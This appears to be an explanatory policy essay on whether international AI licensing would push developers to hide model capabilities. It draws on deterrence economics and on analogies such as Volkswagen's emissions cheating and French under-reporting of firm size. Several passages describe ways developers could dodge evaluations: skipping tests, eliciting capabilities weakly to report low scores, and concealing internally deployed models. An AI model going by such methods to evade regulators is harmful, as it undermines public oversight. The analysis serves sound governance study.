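# Would international AI regulation lead developers to hide capabilities and race in secret?

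## What is the claim, and who makes it?

International regulation of artificial intelligence means rules that several states agree to apply together on building or using AI systems. Most proposals concern frontier models, the most capable systems of their day, which only a few companies can afford to train. A recurring proposal is licensing, which would require developers to get a regulator's permission before training, using or releasing certain models. Critics reply that licensing would backfire because developers would hide what their models can do to avoid needing a licence, and suspicion of hidden work would make rival firms and states race harder.

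Tom Wheeler, who chaired the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) from 2013 to 2017, points out in Brookings' *Licensing AI is not the answer* (2024) that a licence keeps out everyone who lacks one, as well as imposing duties on those who hold it. Mark and Scher call AI licensing "approval regulation" in *Governing AI R&D* (2025). They consider three points at which a government could require approval: before training, before the developer releases the model's weights (the file of numbers that lets anyone who has it run the model), and before it offers access through an online interface. Their examples are the American agencies that certify aircraft, approve drugs and license nuclear reactors. The company has to demonstrate safety through testing and analysis before it gets approval, so the regulator depends heavily on what the company reports.

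Serious proposals exempt small models, so a licensing law needs a threshold, the measured level at which a legal duty begins. A capability threshold is based on what a model can do in tests, while a compute threshold is based on the amount of calculation used to train it, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic. A law can instead use an entity-based trigger, which covers a developer because of its size or spending, regardless of how any model measures.

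Capability thresholds depend on evaluations, which are structured tests of what a model can do or tends to do. According to the law firm Pillsbury, one measure under discussion in Washington in 2023 was whether a program could help someone create novel biological agents. The result of such a test depends partly on elicitation, meaning the effort, tools and prompting that testers use to bring out a model's best performance. A tester who asks once and gives up may record a lower score than one who works on the same model for a week. A developer can therefore influence its own score somewhat without falsifying anything, which is one reason the objection is usually aimed at capability thresholds.

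### The proposal

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, presented the capability version to a US Senate subcommittee on May 16, 2023. He wanted Congress to set up a regulator that would license "any effort above a certain scale of capabilities" (Fox News, *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman invites federal regulation on artificial intelligence*, 2023) and could revoke a licence. He was less definite about international regulation. PBS's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman testifies before Senate Judiciary Committee* (2023) says he proposed "a U.S. or global agency". When Senator Lindsey Graham pressed him about China, Altman said that a world organisation was not strictly necessary but that there had to be controls with "global effect" (Tech Policy Press, *Transcript* of the hearing).

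Six days later he and two co-founders of the company set out a fuller international scheme in OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023). They expected the world would eventually need something like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN body that inspects nuclear facilities. For any effort above a threshold of capability or of resources such as compute, the new body would inspect systems, require audits, test for compliance with safety standards and restrict deployment. Efforts below the threshold would face no licences or audits. Companies could adopt parts of the scheme voluntarily, and individual countries could then implement it. The three also conceded a point that critics of stricter schemes often make, that stopping superintelligence altogether would take something like a global surveillance regime, and even that might fail.

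The objection does not apply equally to every form of international regulation. Under a treaty that leaves each government to license its own developers, a developer with something to hide would have to deceive its own government, or the government might help it deceive the other signatories. Under an international inspectorate, the company and its home state would both face outside inspectors. A more modest agreement would cover only a shared testing standard, so that an evaluation in one country counts in the others. Developers would then have less reason to cheat because no permission would depend on the score, though a bad result could still cost a developer sales or subject it to national rules. The treaty and the inspectorate both need verification, meaning checks by outsiders that a party to a rule or treaty is keeping to it.

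### The claim in five links

Critics tend to make the objection in a sentence or two. Spelled out, it has five links, and evidence could count against any of them:

1. Crossing the threshold is costly. It brings delay, expense, disclosure or the risk of a refusal.
2. The developer knows more than the regulator about what the model can do.
3. Hiding pays. The developer saves more by it than it expects to lose in penalties and in business it could have won by advertising the capability.
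4. Hiding is hard to detect.
5. Rivals who suspect hidden work speed up.

The chance of detection affects the payoff from hiding, so a regulator that catches most cheats makes hiding a bad bet even when the licence is expensive. Someone could accept that developers would hide capabilities and still doubt that an arms race would follow. An arms race is competition in which each side speeds up or takes more risk because it expects the other to do so. Suspicion is enough to cause one, so rivals could race even if every developer were reporting honestly, while a hidden project that nobody suspected would give them no reason to hurry.

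One case, which involved no licence, already provides a little evidence that official attention can harm a developer. In June 2026 a US government directive required Anthropic, a rival of OpenAI, to suspend foreign nationals' access to two of its models after concern about a reported way round their safeguards. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone for 18 days, according to Biometric Update's *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?* (2026). That gives companies some reason to be careful about what they tell officials. But this is only one case, the trigger was a weakness in safeguards rather than a score on a capability test, and most of the damage came from the missing nationality check.

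### Four different ways out

Much of the confusion in this debate comes from using "hiding" for several kinds of behaviour. Suppose a company has a model close to a capability threshold and does not want the licence.

A developer could test a model, find that it is over the legal limit, and report a lower figure. Or it could keep the model for internal deployment, meaning use inside the company before or without public release, and not declare it when the law requires that. Both are concealment, which means giving a regulator false or incomplete information about a model or project, or giving none when it is due.

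A company could stay below a regulatory threshold by stopping training a little early, or by building two narrower models instead of one broad one. If the law permits this, it is threshold avoidance. Lawmakers may even welcome it, because a company that stops short of a dangerous capability has done what the rule was meant to achieve. The rule fails only if a model can stay below the threshold and be just as dangerous.

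The company could decide never to run the biology test. This is strategic ignorance, choosing not to test for something because knowing the result would bring duties or liability. The company's knowledge advantage over an inspector shrinks, because it doesn't have the result either. Inspecting its files would therefore reveal nothing, and the obvious remedy is a duty to test.

A developer could also move the project to a country without the rule. This requires no deception, since the regulator may know where the project has gone but have no authority there. The risk of relocation is a strong argument against one country regulating alone, but a much weaker one against international rules, which exist partly to leave developers fewer places to go. Critics who cite this risk against a global agreement need to show that enough capable countries would stay outside it.

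### What the critics argue

In *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks* (2023), Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor called licensing unenforceable. They were concerned mainly with malicious actors, who could train a model without applying for a licence. Regulators could monitor data centres for large training runs, but the cost of reaching any given capability keeps falling, so they would have to monitor ever smaller users. Narayanan and Kapoor note that training an image classifier to the same performance became 44 times cheaper between 2012 and 2019. They put the cost of training Falcon, then one of the most capable open-source language models, at under $1 million.

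They object less strongly to licensing only the largest training runs, which they consider "perhaps" more feasible. But they argue that a compute threshold would still require extraordinary government powers unless all capable actors complied voluntarily, and that it would work for a few years at most. They also object that licensing would concentrate the market in a handful of firms, which may be right but has no bearing on concealment. Their case supports the link about detection for unlicensed developers, but is much less informative about a licensed company that slants its own test results. They acknowledge that state-of-the-art models were expensive to train, even though the price of a fixed capability falls, so on their argument the first models to escape control would be some way behind the best.

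Wheeler makes a similar argument by comparing AI to pirate radio. One illegal station that the FCC closed while he was there consisted of a laptop and an off-the-shelf transmitter in a Brooklyn attic, and he expects freely available open-source models to make "pirate AI" just as possible. He grants that such models may be smaller and less powerful. The comparison partly works against him, because the FCC did find the station, but it could do so only because radio stations have to transmit, which training runs do not. In the same Brookings commentary, his alternative is behavioural standards for everyone who offers AI and a dedicated agency to enforce them.

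The AI researcher Nora Belrose came closer to the full claim in 2023, when she argued against a pause on AI development. She doubted that a worldwide pause could be achieved, because each state would gain by staying out or by signing and continuing in secret. If only some countries paused, she predicted that illegal labs would rent hardware abroad and care less about safety than legal labs. She expected the legal labs to exploit loopholes in the definition of "frontier", for instance by building models that have fewer parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) than the limit but use them more efficiently. She also expected governments outside the pause to use the chance to get ahead. Her predictions include avoiding thresholds and moving abroad as well as concealment by states and firms.

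A pause is also stricter than a licence. It leaves no lawful way to work above the line, so a developer who wants to continue has to hide or leave. Under licensing, the developer can weigh hiding against the trouble of applying. Belrose's predictions about a pause apply to licensing to the extent that licences are slow, costly or likely to be refused. No AI pause existed to test those predictions. A pause still has advocates, including Representative Yassamin Ansari, a Democrat, who called on Congress in November 2026 to pause advanced AI development and ban artificial superintelligence, according to VOA.

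The most recent of these critics is the physicist Steven Koonin, a former under secretary for science at the US Department of Energy. In his June working paper, *Regulating AI Development*, Koonin (2026) distinguishes the use of AI, which he thinks governments can regulate and already do, from its development, which he thinks no international body could verify because training leaves nothing distinctive for an inspector to look for. He expects states to keep agreements while compliance requires little sacrifice and to defect when it requires more. He expects open democracies to comply visibly, while for authoritarian states compliance would be "optional". A lab that found supervision at home intolerable "could relocate, distribute, or open-source", he adds, and none of these requires deception.

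Koonin supports some oversight. He would require frontier labs operating in the United States to keep detailed records of capabilities, safety evaluations and incidents, which a designated government body could consult in confidence. But he rejects requiring approval before release, and he worries that the record-keeping duty might decay into "compliance theater". Martin and Kelly (2026) take the opposite view on verification in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, where they hold that governments can constrain frontier development and deployment in ways that outsiders can verify and independently audit.

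### What rules exist

As of early December 2026, there is no binding international licensing regime for AI, so evidence for and against the claim has to come from other industries, weaker AI rules, and the behaviour of developers who report voluntarily.

The existing binding rules are regional. The European Union's AI Act imposes duties on developers, and some of these duties depend on a compute threshold. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act imposes transparency and safety obligations, and New York's RAISE Act will do the same from January 1, 2027. A federal executive order of June 2026 set up a voluntary framework for developers to share models with government evaluators. Koonin notes that the order expressly rules out being read to authorize mandatory licensing or preclearance.

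In *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, Stanciuc (2026) reported in September that the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission had called for mandatory testing of frontier AI and a possible international oversight body. The UN General Assembly is due to hold an informal plenary on responsible AI on December 15, ahead of a Global Dialogue on AI Governance in May 2027.

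The United States and China, the two leading AI powers, have agreed to little on AI beyond talking about it. In September the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (its preferred term for AI) and a channel for communicating about incidents. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, observed that it was unclear which incidents would qualify or what each side would tell the other. The two presidents met again in Shenzhen on November 19. China's account of the meeting promised greater cooperation on AI, according to NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War*, while The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* described continuing disputes over AI chips and export controls. The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said afterwards that the presidents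 had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions. VOA found no written statement that mentioned this agreement, which would limit how armies use AI but not how it is developed.

President Trump rejected the larger idea at the same summit. The United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control and stifle SI", he told the assembled leaders, "and we won't allow that to happen" (Hürriyet Daily News, *‘US opposes globalist regulation of AI’*, 2026). An agreement without the United States would leave out the country where OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta are based.

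The news since then concerns voluntary steps. On December 3, the companies that had signed a White House accord on AI safety agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of the month and to have minimum standards for their internal controls in place by January 31, 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The next day, King Charles III and the major AI companies presented principles for "responsible development" at their second gathering in Britain in three months. Work on the principles followed the first gathering, according to the Associated Press's *King Charles III and Tech Leaders Unveil Principles* (2026).

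## When does a threshold make hiding pay?

Economists who ask whether breaking a rule is worthwhile usually start from Becker's *Crime and Punishment* (1974), an essay first published in 1968. Becker assumed that people break a rule when they expect to gain more from doing so than from the best other use of their time and money. On this view, offenders have the same motives as everyone else and differ only in their costs and benefits. He counted tax evasion and other white-collar offences as crimes, so his account also covers a company that misreports a test score.

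In Becker's formula an offence brings in Y, and with probability p the authorities convict the offender and impose a punishment worth f. The offender's expected utility is pU(Y − f) + (1 − p)U(Y), where U is the value the offender puts on each outcome. Someone who is risk-neutral, meaning that only the average outcome matters to them, simply expects Y − pf. For a risk-neutral developer whose model is over a capability threshold, hiding therefore pays if

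B > p(F + L)

A developer that hides saves B but has a chance p of being detected, in which case it pays a fine F and has other losses L, such as customers or access to a market. It breaks even when p equals B / (F + L). If B is larger than F + L, the break-even chance is above 100 percent, so no amount of inspection will deter the developer.

### A worked example

There is no licensing regime from which to take a value for F, so the nearest real figure comes from the EU's AI Act. According to the European Commission's *Article 101*, the Commission may fine a provider of a general-purpose AI model up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover in the preceding financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. It may do so if the provider intentionally or negligently breaks the Act's rules, gives the Commission misleading information or refuses access to a model for an evaluation.

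Suppose a hypothetical developer has a turnover of $40 billion and would gain $2 billion by avoiding a licensing delay. If the maximum fine is $1.2 billion, the developer would come out $800 million ahead even if it were certain to be caught, so the fine alone would not deter it. If detection also cost it $10 billion in lost market access, it would have $11.2 billion at stake, and hiding would stop paying once the chance of detection passed about 18 percent.

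The table changes one or two of these numbers at a time. All the amounts are invented, in billions of dollars.

| Case | B | F | L | Hiding stops paying once p passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine only | 2 | 1.2 | 0 | never |
| Fine and lost market access | 2 | 1.2 | 10 | 18% |
| Half the loss of access | 2 | 1.2 | 5 | 32% |
| Twice the loss of access | 2 | 1.2 | 20 | 9% |
| Twice the fine | 2 | 2.4 | 10 | 16% |
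| Shorter delay | 1 | 1.2 | 10 | 9% |
| Much longer delay | 6 | 1.2 | 10 | 54% |
| Licence almost certain to be refused | 15 | 1.2 | 10 | never |

Doubling the fine barely changes the result, while halving the loss of market access changes it a lot. With no loss of access, the fine would have to exceed 5 percent of turnover to deter this developer if detection were certain, and 10 percent if the regulator caught half of all cheats.

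Actual fines could be well below the maximum. The Commission must consider the nature, gravity and duration of the infringement, and the fine must be proportionate as well as dissuasive. According to the table in Steptoe's *EU AI Act Decoded*, the Act's higher tier of 7 percent or €35 million applies to prohibited uses of AI. The same table gives a ceiling of only 1 percent or €7.5 million for misleading national authorities, as opposed to the Commission.

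The maximum fine also depends on how the Act measures turnover. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #11* notes that fines are based on the whole group's turnover, which makes it harder for a large company to limit its fine by using a small subsidiary. But Article 101 uses the previous year's figure, so a company whose revenue has since doubled faces a maximum of 1.5 percent of its current revenue. A new lab with billions from investors and hardly any sales faces a maximum of €15 million, which is trivial compared with the cost of training a frontier model.

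The inequality also assumes that a developer keeps the benefit of hiding even if it is caught. If the regulator catches the developer early and makes it stop and apply for a licence, the developer loses the $2 billion as well. Hiding is then profitable only if (1 − p)B is greater than p(F + L). In the example with the fine alone, hiding stops being profitable when the chance of detection reaches 62.5 percent. So a fine of 3 percent can deter hiding if detection comes early enough to cancel the head start.

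### What moves B and L

An international agreement raises L directly. The EU's rules for general-purpose models already apply to any provider that puts a model on the EU market, wherever it is established, according to the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024). Moving abroad therefore does not exempt a developer that wants European customers. If exclusion from one market costs $10 billion, and a second market of the same size joins the agreement, the loss doubles and the break-even chance of detection falls from 18 to 9 percent. Probably the best reply to critics of international rules that follows from the inequality is that each country that joins makes hiding less worthwhile, even if no more inspectors are hired.

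It depends on governments being willing to carry out the threat. A government whose hospitals and ministries rely on a company's model may hesitate to ban it. If the developer sees a 50 percent chance of actually being excluded, the expected loss is $5 billion and the break-even chance goes back up to 32 percent. For a model the company plans to use only internally, L may be smaller still, unless the regulator can also exclude the company's other products.

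B depends on how the licensing body behaves. If it grants licences quickly and predictably, a developer gains little by hiding, so B is small. If refusal is likely, B approaches the value of the whole project. B also grows when a rival is close behind. A developer that expects a six-month lead to decide the market will treat a six-month delay as losing the market, and a state that expects such a lead to decide military power may put no upper limit on B.

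Regulators can raise the chance of detection, p, or the fine, F. Inspectors cost money, while a heavier fine costs almost nothing to write into law. Becker showed that for risk-neutral offenders, the cheapest policy is therefore a tiny chance of detection with an enormous punishment. The AI Act rules this out by capping fines, and a firm can't lose more than it has in any case. Becker also notes that judges and juries may refuse to convict when the penalty seems too harsh.

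Attitudes to risk also matter. Becker showed that a rise in the chance of conviction deters risk-seekers more than an equal percentage rise in the punishment, and that the reverse holds for people who dislike risk. The American crime data he cited suggested that offenders liked risk, but those data covered felonies such as robbery and car theft, so they are weak evidence about companies. A start-up that will fail without a breakthrough may well seek risk, while an established firm that answers to shareholders probably won't.

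Stricter enforcement can even reduce disclosure. Dye (2017), in *Optimal disclosure decisions when there are penalties for nondisclosure*, modelled a seller who owes damages to buyers for withholding an estimate of an asset's value. The seller disclosed less often when the damages or the chance of being caught rose, presumably because buyers will pay more for an asset that comes with a possible claim against the seller. A fine paid to the state gives customers no such claim, so Dye's result is a weak objection to licensing penalties.

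### Crowding just below the line

A sharp threshold also gives some developers a reason to stop just below it. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that each point on a capability test adds $100 million to a developer's profit, and that a licence costing $2 billion becomes compulsory at 70 points. A developer that could build a model scoring 75 would earn $600 million more from it than from a model scoring 69, but would have to pay $2 billion for the licence, so it does better to stop at 69. The same is true of every developer whose model would score from 70 to 88, because the extra profit doesn't exceed the licence fee until the score is above 89. The theory therefore predicts a cluster of models just below the threshold and a gap above it.

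The crowd could include both threshold avoidance and concealment, and a regulator could not tell them apart from the reported scores alone. But being able to avoid the threshold lawfully makes concealment less attractive. The developer with the 75-point model can lawfully escape the licence by giving up $600 million, so cheating saves it $600 million rather than $2 billion. With $11.2 billion at stake, cheating stops paying once the chance of detection passes about 5 percent. The temptation is greater for a developer well above the threshold, which would have to give up far more to stay below it.

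Lawmakers could also make the duties increase gradually with the score instead of imposing them all at once. If the duties cost $50 million for each point above 70, every extra point is still worth having and no developer gains by stopping at 69. But every developer above 70 could then save a little by understating its score, whereas under a single cutoff a few could save a lot. The EU instead lets the European Commission designate additional models as posing systemic risk, the category with the heaviest duties for general-purpose models, based on criteria such as the number of users or access to tools. A developer that keeps its model under the compute threshold therefore can't be sure of avoiding those duties.

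Firms also cluster at a threshold when the law sets a minimum. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025; published in PNAS in 2026), which critics of regulation could easily misread, shows this in a model with two firms. A generalist builds a general-purpose system and invests in its safety, then a specialist adapts the system for a particular use and can add more safety. The firms share the revenue that safety brings in, but each pays for its own investment, and the cost rises with the square of the amount.

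In one of their examples, the final product reaches a safety level of 0.50 without regulation. When the regulator requires the specialist alone to reach 0.49, safety falls to 0.49. The generalist knows that the specialist must now meet the minimum, so it cuts its own spending and leaves the work to the specialist. If the firms split the revenue equally, the formulas give the same fall in safety to the required minimum for any minimum between 0.375 and 0.50. Laufer and his co-authors prove that, for every split that leaves both firms a share, some weak rule on the specialist alone will reduce safety in this way.

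Stronger rules on both firms had the opposite effect. With a minimum of 0.5 for the generalist and 1.0 for the specialist, safety doubled and both firms earned more than without regulation. Each firm wanted the other to invest more but couldn't trust a promise to do so, and the law made such promises binding. Laufer and colleagues suggest this may help explain why some companies call for regulation.

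The result comes from free-riding, and it counts against the assumption that a stricter rule must be worse for the companies under it. It is no evidence that licensing leads to concealment, because nobody in the model hides anything and the regulator enforces the minimum with strict penalties. Still, the specialist would gain by cutting its own investment at the last step if it could do so without being caught, so even a rule that leaves every firm better off needs some chance of detection.

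### When silence gives a developer away

A regulator may not need to catch a developer that stays silent if it can draw the right conclusion from the silence. *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) illustrates this with boxes of apples. Buyers know that a box holds up to 100 apples and that the seller knows how many are inside. The seller may say nothing but may not lie, and anyone can count the apples afterwards. A buyer who hears nothing should conclude that the box is empty, because a seller with three apples would have said "at least three". By the same reasoning, "at least six" means exactly six. Sellers therefore reveal everything, even bad news, a result economists call unraveling.

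Milgrom (1981) reached the same conclusion in *Good News and Bad News* for what he called a persuasion game. In one of his examples, a regulated firm tries to influence a regulator. The firm can withhold any of its data but can't falsify it. If communication costs nothing and the regulator can detect any withholding, the regulator assumes the worst about whatever is withheld, so the firm does best to disclose everything.

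Under a capability threshold, a developer benefits from showing that its model is weak, so one with a harmless model would want to prove it. The regulator could then presume that any developer offering no proof was above the threshold. A licensing law could include this presumption by requiring large developers to get a licence for each new model unless they had shown that it fell below the threshold, so they would gain nothing by staying silent.

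But it is hard to prove that a model is weak. A seller can show that a box contains at least six apples by taking out six, but has to empty the box to show that it contains no more, and no evaluation tests everything an AI model can do. Solving a problem proves that a model can do it, but a failure may only reflect poor elicitation. Grossman's argument needs claims that outsiders can check, and they often can't check a developer's claim that its model can't do something. Milgrom's condition about withholding also fails for a project that the regulator has never heard of, because the regulator doesn't know that anyone is withholding information.

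A developer that would hide its model's strength from the regulator still has good reason to show it to investors, who will take silence as a sign of weakness. The regulator will also see any public announcement. Gertner, Gibbons and Scharfstein studied a similar conflict in *Simultaneous Signalling to the Capital and Product Markets* (1988), where a firm's financing contract reveals information to both investors and a second party, such as a competitor. In the outcomes they considered reasonable, the firm's behaviour maximized the gross profit it could expect before learning whether its own news was good or bad, taking the second party's reaction into account. If developers behave the same way, how much they reveal will depend on whether they gain more from investors and customers by being open than they lose through the regulator's response.

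The deterrence inequality can include the business that a developer gives up by keeping quiet, A. Hiding then pays only if B > A + p(F + L). In the worked example, if A is $1 billion, the break-even chance of detection falls from 18 to 9 percent. If A is $2 billion, hiding never pays, even without inspectors. A developer could try to keep A small by showing its results privately to a few investors, but each investor might leak them, which raises p.

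This commercial pressure works best for capabilities that people pay for. A developer wants customers to know how well its model writes software. Almost nobody will pay more for a model because it can help create a novel pathogen, so for that ability A is close to zero and a false report loses the developer almost no sales. A model that is very good at general science is more likely to be good at dangerous biology, so a regulator can treat an impressive product launch as a reason to look closer, but it would still need the biology test. If the company keeps the model for internal deployment, there may be no launch either.

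### Choosing not to test

Unraveling also fails if some firms don't know their own product. Polinsky and Shavell (2010), in *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*, modelled firms that don't at first know how much harm their product does but can pay to find out. When disclosure is voluntary, firms that learn good news announce it and firms that learn bad news keep quiet. Buyers are wary of the silent firms but can't assume the worst, because they can't tell which ones have bad news and which never ran a test.

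A law that makes firms disclose what they know stops them from hiding bad results, but it also makes knowledge less valuable to them. When disclosure is voluntary, a test can only help the firm, which is free to ignore a bad result, but when disclosure is mandatory, a bad result lowers sales. Polinsky and Shavell show that fewer firms will then test. Some still do, because in their model information always has some value to the firm, which can adjust its price once it knows the risk.

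A licence can remove even that value. Suppose a biology test costs $10 million and has a 20 percent chance of a bad result. A clean result is worth $100 million in extra sales, while a bad one triggers the $2 billion delay if the developer has to report it. Without a duty to report, the test is worth $70 million on average, so the developer runs it. The duty turns that gain into an average loss of $330 million, so the developer skips the test. These numbers are also invented, but the conclusion doesn't depend on them closely, because any large cost that follows only from a known bad result will discourage testing.

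Economists disagree about how much this matters. Shavell's *Acquisition and Disclosure of Information Prior to Sale* (1994) concluded that voluntary disclosure leads to too much investigation and that sellers should have to disclose. The later model found that either rule could be better for society, because under voluntary disclosure more firms test and more good news comes out. *Disclosure Rules in Contract Law* adds that mandatory disclosure is no longer ideal when owners already know more than buyers before they investigate. AI developers are surely in that position, because they watch a model improve throughout its training. Those who suspect the worst have the most reason to skip the test, so a regulator can treat a missing test as bad news.

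A duty to test is the more direct remedy. Polinsky and Shavell point out that if a government could perfectly control how much firms investigate, a duty to disclose would do no harm, since firms could no longer respond by testing less. A missing report is also much easier to spot than a false one, so p is high for a developer that ignores the duty altogether.

But regulators can only demand the tests they think of. Polinsky and Shavell give two American examples. Bicycle makers had to test their brakes for a 150-pound rider but not for a heavier one, and they did not have to test how long the brake cables last. Mattress makers had to test resistance to a flame for 30 minutes, but not whether the smoke was toxic. An AI developer required to run a named biology test could comply fully without checking for dangers the regulator had left off the list. It could also make little effort to elicit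 the model's capabilities during the named test, and so report a low score without learning anything it would need to hide.

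## What did firms in other industries do when a test decided whether they could sell?

Every new car on sale in the United States needs a certificate from the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), and its manufacturer must certify that it meets federal pollution limits, according to the California Air Resources Board's *EPA, California Notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act Violations*. New drugs need similar approval from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Both systems resemble the licensing that critics expect AI developers to cheat. Other laws impose different duties above and below a threshold rather than controlling sales, and economists have studied how firms behave near such thresholds.

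### Volkswagen's emissions tests

Software in Volkswagen's diesel cars detected when a car was in an official emissions test and turned on the full pollution controls only during the test. In normal driving, the cars emitted nitrogen oxides (NOx), a group of air pollutants, at up to 40 times the legal limit. EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations* puts the number sold in the United States at about 590,000, from model years 2009 to 2016. Worldwide, 11 million vehicles reportedly had the software, according to the Congressional Research Service.

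The engineers who exposed this weren't looking for cheats. In November 2012 the International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a non-profit research group, asked for proposals to test diesel cars sold in America. It hoped to show European lawmakers that low NOx emissions were feasible, according to a timeline by CAFEE (2019), the West Virginia University centre that did the work. The centre proposed a budget of about $194,000 with several options and received about $69,000, according to slides by Carder, Besch and colleagues (2016).

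The team tested three cars in the spring of 2013, measuring their exhaust with portable equipment on set routes in California. They also drove one car nearly 4,000 kilometres, mostly on highways between California and Washington State, and tested two of the cars in the Californian regulator's laboratory, according to ICCT's *In-use emissions testing of light-duty diesel vehicles in the U.S.* On the road, one Volkswagen exceeded the NOx limit by a factor of 15 to 35 and another by a factor of 5 to 20, according to WVU Today's *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles* (2015).

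These results did not prove that Volkswagen had cheated. Dan Carder, one of the engineers, said that road emissions three or four times the laboratory level would not have surprised him. A factor of 20 pointed to a different way of controlling emissions, but the study didn't cover whether carmakers had negotiated this with regulators (WVU Today, *WVU emissions researchers help address automotive industry and regulatory challenges on clean diesel issues*, 2017). Thompson, Carder and colleagues submitted their report, *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States*, in May 2014, but Volkswagen's engineers did not admit to the device until September 2015.

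Anyone who checks an AI developer's test scores will face the same difficulty. Scores depend partly on how well the tester elicits the model's capabilities, so an outsider and the developer can get different results even if both are honest. The checker needs to know how large that difference can be before treating a gap as evidence of lying.

In June 2016 US regulators announced a partial settlement of $14.7 billion, or about $25,000 for each of the American cars. With a penalty that large, cheating worth $2 billion would have lost money on average if the chance of detection was above about 14 percent. Whoever approved the software presumably thought detection was much less likely than that, or never imagined such a large penalty, so the eventual penalty can't have deterred them much.

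Volkswagen's cheating was cheap to detect because outsiders could get hold of the cars and drive them. Volkswagen also wasn't paying the testers, and who pays mattered in an experiment with pollution auditors in Gujarat, India. Outsiders can test an AI model in much the same way once it is on public sale, but not while a developer keeps it for internal deployment.

The emissions limit may still have been worth having despite the cheating. According to the EPA, the NOx limit for diesel cars from the mid-1990s to the mid-2000s was 1.25 grams per mile, while the Volkswagen Jetta diesel later had to meet 0.07 grams. The agency cautions that features such as averaging across cars make the two hard to compare. If they are compared directly, a car that emitted more than about 18 times the new limit also exceeded the old one. One of the Volkswagens in the road tests was above that level over most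 of its range of results, and the other was mostly below it. The stricter limit therefore did little or nothing to reduce emissions from the worst of these cars, but its overall effect depends on how much it reduced emissions from other cars.

### Heavier cars in Japan

Japan sets fuel-economy targets by weight class, with easier targets for heavier cars. A car just below a class boundary can move into the next class by gaining a few kilograms. A company has to meet the targets only on average across its sales, so it can still sell a car that misses its own target, but it has a reason to add weight.

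Ito and Sallee (2014), in *The Economics of Attribute-Based Regulation*, looked for signs of this among all the new cars on sale in Japan from 2001 to 2013, roughly 1,200 to 1,700 versions a year. They sorted the cars into 10-kilogram groups and fitted a smooth curve to the number in each group, leaving out the groups at the steps, to estimate how many cars there would have been at each weight if the steps had made no difference. The bulge is any surplus above the curve at a step. At 1,520 kilograms, they found nearly four times as many cars as the curve predicted. They estimated that carmakers had made about 10 percent of all cars heavier, by 110 kilograms on average.

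When Japan introduced new steps in 2009, the bulges moved to the new weights. Something else could cause a bulge, such as many carmakers sharing a popular design, but the move is very hard to explain except as a response to the rule.

This was threshold avoidance, and it was lawful because the cars really were heavier. But it still did harm, because heavier cars use more fuel, which works against the rule's purpose, and are more dangerous to people outside them. Ito and Sallee put the cost of the extra deaths at about $1 billion a year. The estimate is rough, partly because it assumes that 10 percent of the cars people bought were affected, while the data count each version of a car once, regardless of how many were sold.

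Despite its measurable perverse effect, the weight-based standard was more efficient in their simulations than a single standard for all cars when companies couldn't trade credits for beating the standard. It spread the costs of compliance more evenly. A single standard with credit trading did better still.

### French firms with 49 employees

In the 2000s, a French firm that reached 50 employees had to set up a works council (an elected body representing the staff), a health and safety committee and a profit-sharing plan, among other duties. *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution* (Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen, 2016) studied the effect in tax data from 1995 to 2007. The number of firms normally falls as size increases, following a power law. France had more firms just below 50 employees than this pattern predicts and fewer just above. At larger sizes, the numbers followed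 a similar pattern at a lower level.

They used the size of that drop to estimate that the duties cost firms the equivalent of a 2.3 percent tax on labour. They put the loss to the economy at 3.4 percent of GDP, or 1.3 percent if wages could fall freely. They also found that firms just below the line were unusually productive, as one would expect if some good firms had stopped growing to avoid the duties. They described staying small as a legal form of avoidance.

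In *Under-Reporting of Firm Size Around Size-Dependent Regulation Thresholds*, Askenazy, Breda and Pecheu (2022) attribute the bulge at 49 employees to employers under-reporting their size. The tax data contain the number of employees that each employer declared. When the researchers instead counted employees from social security records, which cover each employee separately, the bulge disappeared.

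The share of firms that declared too few employees rose from about 50 to 70 percent around the 50-employee threshold. Firms with 50 employees were especially likely to leave out one, firms with 51 to leave out two, and so on, which brought them to 49. Some firms more than 20 employees over the threshold did this too. Random mistakes would not produce that pattern. Many firms do seem to have made such mistakes as well, since only 10 to 20 percent declared exactly the number in the records, even at sizes where they had nothing to gain from a wrong one.

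Firms risked little by declaring 49 employees. The number generally didn't affect their taxes, and tax officials didn't usually check it. But it was often the only figure that unions and employees could look up. The share of firms with a works council jumped from about 25 to 60 percent at a declared size of 50, but did not jump at an actual size of 50.

The same employers kept much better social security records. Askenazy, Breda and colleagues (2022) note in a policy brief, *Do French companies under-report their workforce at 49 employees to get around the law?*, that errors in those records carry heavy fines and that payroll software has had to produce the filing automatically since 2006. Another reason may be that firms had less to gain by falsifying the social security figures, since nobody used them to enforce the duties at 50 employees.

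The two teams still disagree about the cost of the rules. Garicano and colleagues reported similar estimates from tax and social security data, because their method depends mainly on the drop in the number of firms beyond the threshold and much less on the bulge. Askenazy and colleagues suspect that the true cost is lower, because many firms were not complying. Both teams are estimating what the duties cost, and treating the duties as a tax leaves out whatever employees gain from a works council or a share of the profits.

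The social security evidence on the cause of the bulge seems stronger to me. It supports an important point made by critics of licensing, that many firms will misreport which side of a threshold they are on if they do the counting and nobody checks.

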